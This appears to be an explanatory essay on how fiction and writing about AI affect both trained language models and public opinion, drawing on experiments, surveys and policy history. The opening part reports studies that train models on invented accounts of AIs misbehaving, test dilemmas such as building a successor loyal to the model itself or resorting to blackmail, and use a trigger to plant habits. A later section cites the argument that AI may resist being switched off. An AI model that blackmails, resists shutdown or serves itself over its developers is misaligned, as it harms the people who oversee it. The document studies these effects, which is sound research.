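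In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For one model, they filtered out nearly all discussion of AI, including anything that mentioned HAL 9000. For two others, they added invented documents about AIs behaving badly or well, which made up about 1 per cent of the text. They then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, and counted how often it chose the bad one. A language model had written the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. In one, based on *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to build a successor that is loyal to the model's developers or to the model itself.

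| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, questions from articles | Bad choices, questions from textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents covered the same situations as the article questions but not the textbook ones, so the last column is the better test. There, good examples helped a great deal and extra bad examples made no difference. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the figures of 45 and 51 per cent are little evidence that the models favour wrongdoing. After the kind of further training that companies use, the model trained on extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

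The filtering experiment shows that text about AI can make a small model behave worse, but the filter removed safety research and news as well as novels. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction alone, it worked poorly. They used classics rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion for Huck, and nearly 29,000 stories about another virtuous being. They suggest that the stories contain too much plot and scenery, or that such small models cannot apply a lesson from a story to a question about deceiving their developers. Some of the stories came from a group named Hyperstition.

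OpenAI ran an independent test on a larger model and published it in March 2026 as *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. Its researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training. On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference between the three.

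In the blackmail test, the copy trained on good examples did best, but even the one trained on bad examples did better than the copy trained on neither. That is hard to reconcile with the simple theory that models imitate whatever AIs appear in their training data. Training on examples of misbehaviour may also teach a model to recognise it, or to recognise a test. OpenAI used Tice's documents rather than Anthropic's stories, so its results do not show that Anthropic's were wrong. They do make it risky to assume that other companies would get the same benefit.

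Stories about human villains might also influence AI models. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained a model on 6,000 stories about human characters. In one set, a trigger made helpful characters talk about bees and dismissive characters talk about crows. After training, the model's ordinary assistant picked up the habit of talking about bees. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it was more likely to pick up the one about crows. If models learn most from the characters they already resemble, the Terminator may be fairly harmless as training material. HAL would be a worse influence because he is polite, hard-working and eager to help before he starts killing the crew.

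## What surveys and experiments show about stories and opinions

The common claim that films about wicked machines made the public afraid of AI is hard to test, because hardly anyone in Britain or the United States has grown up without hearing of the Terminator. Testing the effect of such stories is easier with language models, because researchers can train one model on them and another without them, then compare the two.

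Campaigners have some reason to believe that stories shape opinions about AI. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI and nuclear weapons, recalls that every early article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". But Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, noticed that some journalists use Skynet, the machine intelligence in the Terminator films, to stand for the danger, while others use it to make fun of people who believe in the danger.

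The best evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to watch either a frightening film or something else, then question both groups immediately and again some weeks later. Surveys of what people watch and what they fear are cheaper, but people choose their own films, and someone who already worries about machines may seek out films about killer robots or avoid them.

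A survey that ignores age could also mislead a researcher. Suppose 60 per cent of young people and 20 per cent of old people watch science fiction, and 30 per cent of the young and 50 per cent of the old fear AI, whether or not they watch it. In a survey with equal numbers of young and old people, 35 per cent of viewers would fear AI, compared with 43 per cent of non-viewers. Science fiction would seem to reassure people even though it had no effect.

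### Eight hopes and fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) sorts the ideas in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four hopes and four matching fears. The hope for a life without work, for example, goes with the fear of becoming redundant. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked the British public about all eight in an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to match the population.

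| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the armed forces | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Please people so well that they prefer it to each other | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
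| Let people live for ever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Many people had heard of the machine uprising shown in films, but more had heard that AI would replace them. Only a fifth remembered hearing that people might prefer AI to one another, yet half found the idea concerning. This is some evidence against the view that fears come mainly from familiar stories, although the question about replacement also mentioned relationships, so some people may have confused the two ideas.

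Before showing people the eight ideas, Cave and colleagues asked them to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Fiction may still have influenced the answers, since people can remember an idea from a film without remembering the film.

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) found far more mentions of science fiction by letting people talk for longer. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering, half in 2021 and 2022 and half after ChatGPT came out. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it.

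Few students believed the films. Most thought the films exaggerated real problems and that anything like an uprising was one or two centuries away. The films affected what the students could picture more than what they expected. They easily described a terrible future, with burning cities and robot dictators, but when Vicsek and Pinter asked them to describe a wonderful one, they tended to mention better healthcare or a robot that washes the dishes. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. Because the two groups were made up of different students, the comparison is suggestive but cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

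### Viewers and readers

In a 2020 survey by the University of Delaware, keen viewers of science fiction were more favourable to AI than people who watched none, 55 per cent of whom supported developing it. The keen viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. This does not show that the films made them optimistic, because people who like technology probably choose to watch films about it, but it does not fit the simple claim that frightening films make people afraid of AI in general.

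Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to an experiment when they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, as they describe on the politics site Good Authority. They used the term "killer robots" with only some people. Before asking about the weapons, they also asked half the sample which science fiction films they had seen. Neither change affected opinion overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just answered the questions about films. Young and Carpenter did not show anyone a film, so they tested only whether a reminder makes a difference. Carpenter had already argued that campaigners against these weapons were drawing on existing public fear rather than creating it.

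Fiction can make a strange machine less frightening, though people usually expect the opposite. In an experiment that Martina Mara and Markus Appel reported in 2015, 75 people met Telenoid, a pale robot with a human face and stumps for arms. Some first read a short story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet and some read nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot the least eerie. The study was small and the story was friendly, so the result is little evidence of how *The Terminator* affects its viewers.

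Non-fiction can alarm people, at least in the short term. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 Americans read three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers calculated that the answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not, and the answers about safety testing were 37 times more likely. But readers' views on whether people might lose control of AI did not clearly change.

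Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so taking two surveys about AI may explain some of the change. In the main experiment, which had a comparison group, another 718 people read neutral articles that either described AI as thinking and deciding or avoided such words. The wording made almost no difference.

AI ethicists complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a digital research programme of the Zurich universities, concern about present problems stayed high even after people had read dramatic warnings. The experiments are good evidence about how such warnings affect readers, but not about whether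 they change how politicians divide their time.

People's worries about AI seem to rise and fall together. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns and found that a single general level of worry accounted for about half the variation in their answers. A poll about extinction may therefore partly measure how uneasy people feel about AI as a whole.

### Polls on extinction, jobs and regulation

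The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and was 50 per cent in June 2025.

Old films can hardly explain a sudden jump, since the first *Terminator* came out in 1984. But ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and the following spring newspapers reported warnings of extinction from famous AI researchers. People's own experience of AI and the news about it changed at the same time, so the poll cannot separate their effects. The films may still have made the news more frightening by giving people something to picture.

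Fear that AI could cause human extinction was common in Britain well before chatbots were widely used. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 36 per cent of the British public thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, and 60 per cent expected it to reduce the number of jobs within ten years.

Job losses still worry more people than extinction does. In August 2025, 71 per cent of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they were concerned about AI putting too many people permanently out of work. Two months earlier, 43 per cent told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race. The higher figure in the more recent *Politico* poll does not by itself show that fear has grown, because that poll asked how much risk people saw, not how concerned they were. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*,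 a paper for campaigners, concludes that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and recommends talking about nearer harms such as unemployment.

Most people surveyed also want regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans (88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans) wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if this slowed development. In Britain, ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies, even if development slowed. More than half supported funding retraining with a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports that majorities would slow AI down to protect jobs.

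American opinion on AI does not follow party lines closely. Pew found in 2025 that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were mainly concerned about AI. They differed more on regulation, as 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. Republicans held the presidency at the time, which may fully explain this difference.

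These majorities may be less firm than they look. Simperl warns that the public gives AI much less attention than experts do. The wording of the questions matters too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question on whether "AI requires regulation", which people can agree with without accepting any trade-off. Gallup and King's College asked a better question because they mentioned the trade-off.

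People may also want one thing as citizens and another as customers. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) discuss how to run experiments on technology that does not exist yet. In their research on self-driving cars, participants wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers. Someone could likewise vote to slow AI development and still buy the newest AI product.

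### What separates worried researchers from the rest

The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, covered 2,778 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of one question, about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Before the public discussion at Harvard that the paper studied, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 per cent, but people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

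In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these numbers. He emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied, mostly academics. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can always switch off and one that saw it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea behind Omohundro's warning about machines that resist being switched off.

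Field infers that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But as with watching films, the cause may run the other way, because worried people are more likely to read about the danger. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly recruited from a single fellowship, and they would naturally be both worried and familiar with the arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the effect of argument more directly in 2023. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many of the sceptics did expect serious trouble from AI eventually, but over centuries. AI has since advanced faster than most people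 expected, which ought to have moved the sceptics more than eight weeks of discussion did.

Researchers can also be less keen on new laws than the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both groups about AI that might have feelings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public gave an average of 0.81 to the idea that governments should regulate now, while researchers gave it −0.09. Both groups clearly rejected having no regulation at all.

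### Japan, China and India

Opinion of AI varies greatly between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. In Ipsos's 2023 survey, 63 per cent of Americans said AI products made them nervous, compared with 23 per cent of Japanese people.

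Hollywood's robots are famous in nearly all these countries. If the films were enough to cause fear, South Koreans should be much more afraid than they are. The Hungarian students Vicsek and Pinter studied mentioned no Hungarian science fiction, which shows how widely American stories have spread. In Poland, a report by SWPS University's *From the Matrix to Westworld* team found that the most common worry, at 48 per cent, was that AI could take human form. That sounds like a fear from the cinema, but Italians were about as concerned as Americans without sharing the English-speaking world's literary tradition.

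*Astro Boy* cannot explain why people in China are enthusiastic about AI, though it is often used to explain why people in Japan are calm about it. People in China have seen technology advance and incomes rise together for decades, which may matter more than any story, but South Korea is already rich and its people are calm too. The Indian evidence is especially hard to interpret. Ipsos surveys people online, and warns that its Indian and Chinese samples are more urban and educated than those countries' populations. Pew found that only 14 per cent of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI.

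### From stories to laws

Governments have their own stories about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a 2022 comparison by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and concluded that the state must take the lead. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such promises can then commit a government, because it invests money based on them and needs to show results. Onur Bakiner read 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that companies, campaigners and other groups disagreed about what AI is and how far law should guide it.

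Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, Marc Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded. They argue that all three camps treat the future as fixed and so leave governments with fewer options. Their evidence partly contradicts this, since MIRI wants governments to halt AI development and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. One text per camp is a small sample, and they claim only that these stories have the "potential" to affect policy.

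Stories occasionally appear in official texts. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that began by mentioning Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots, and declared that Asimov's Laws applied to the people who design, make and operate robots. But the resolution was not binding, and the AI Act of 2024 mostly sorts AI systems by their use, an approach that draws little from Asimov.

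A film can also influence policy through one powerful viewer, but a *Mission: Impossible* film probably had little effect on Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Biden watched the film, which has an AI villain, a few months before he signed the order in October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. But officials were already working on AI policy, and Reed said Biden had also seen fake images of himself and heard about voice cloning.

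Ronald Reagan is a stronger example. In June 1983 he watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. As Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked his top general whether this could really happen. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers from intruders. It did not address the film's other danger, a machine that could start a war by itself.
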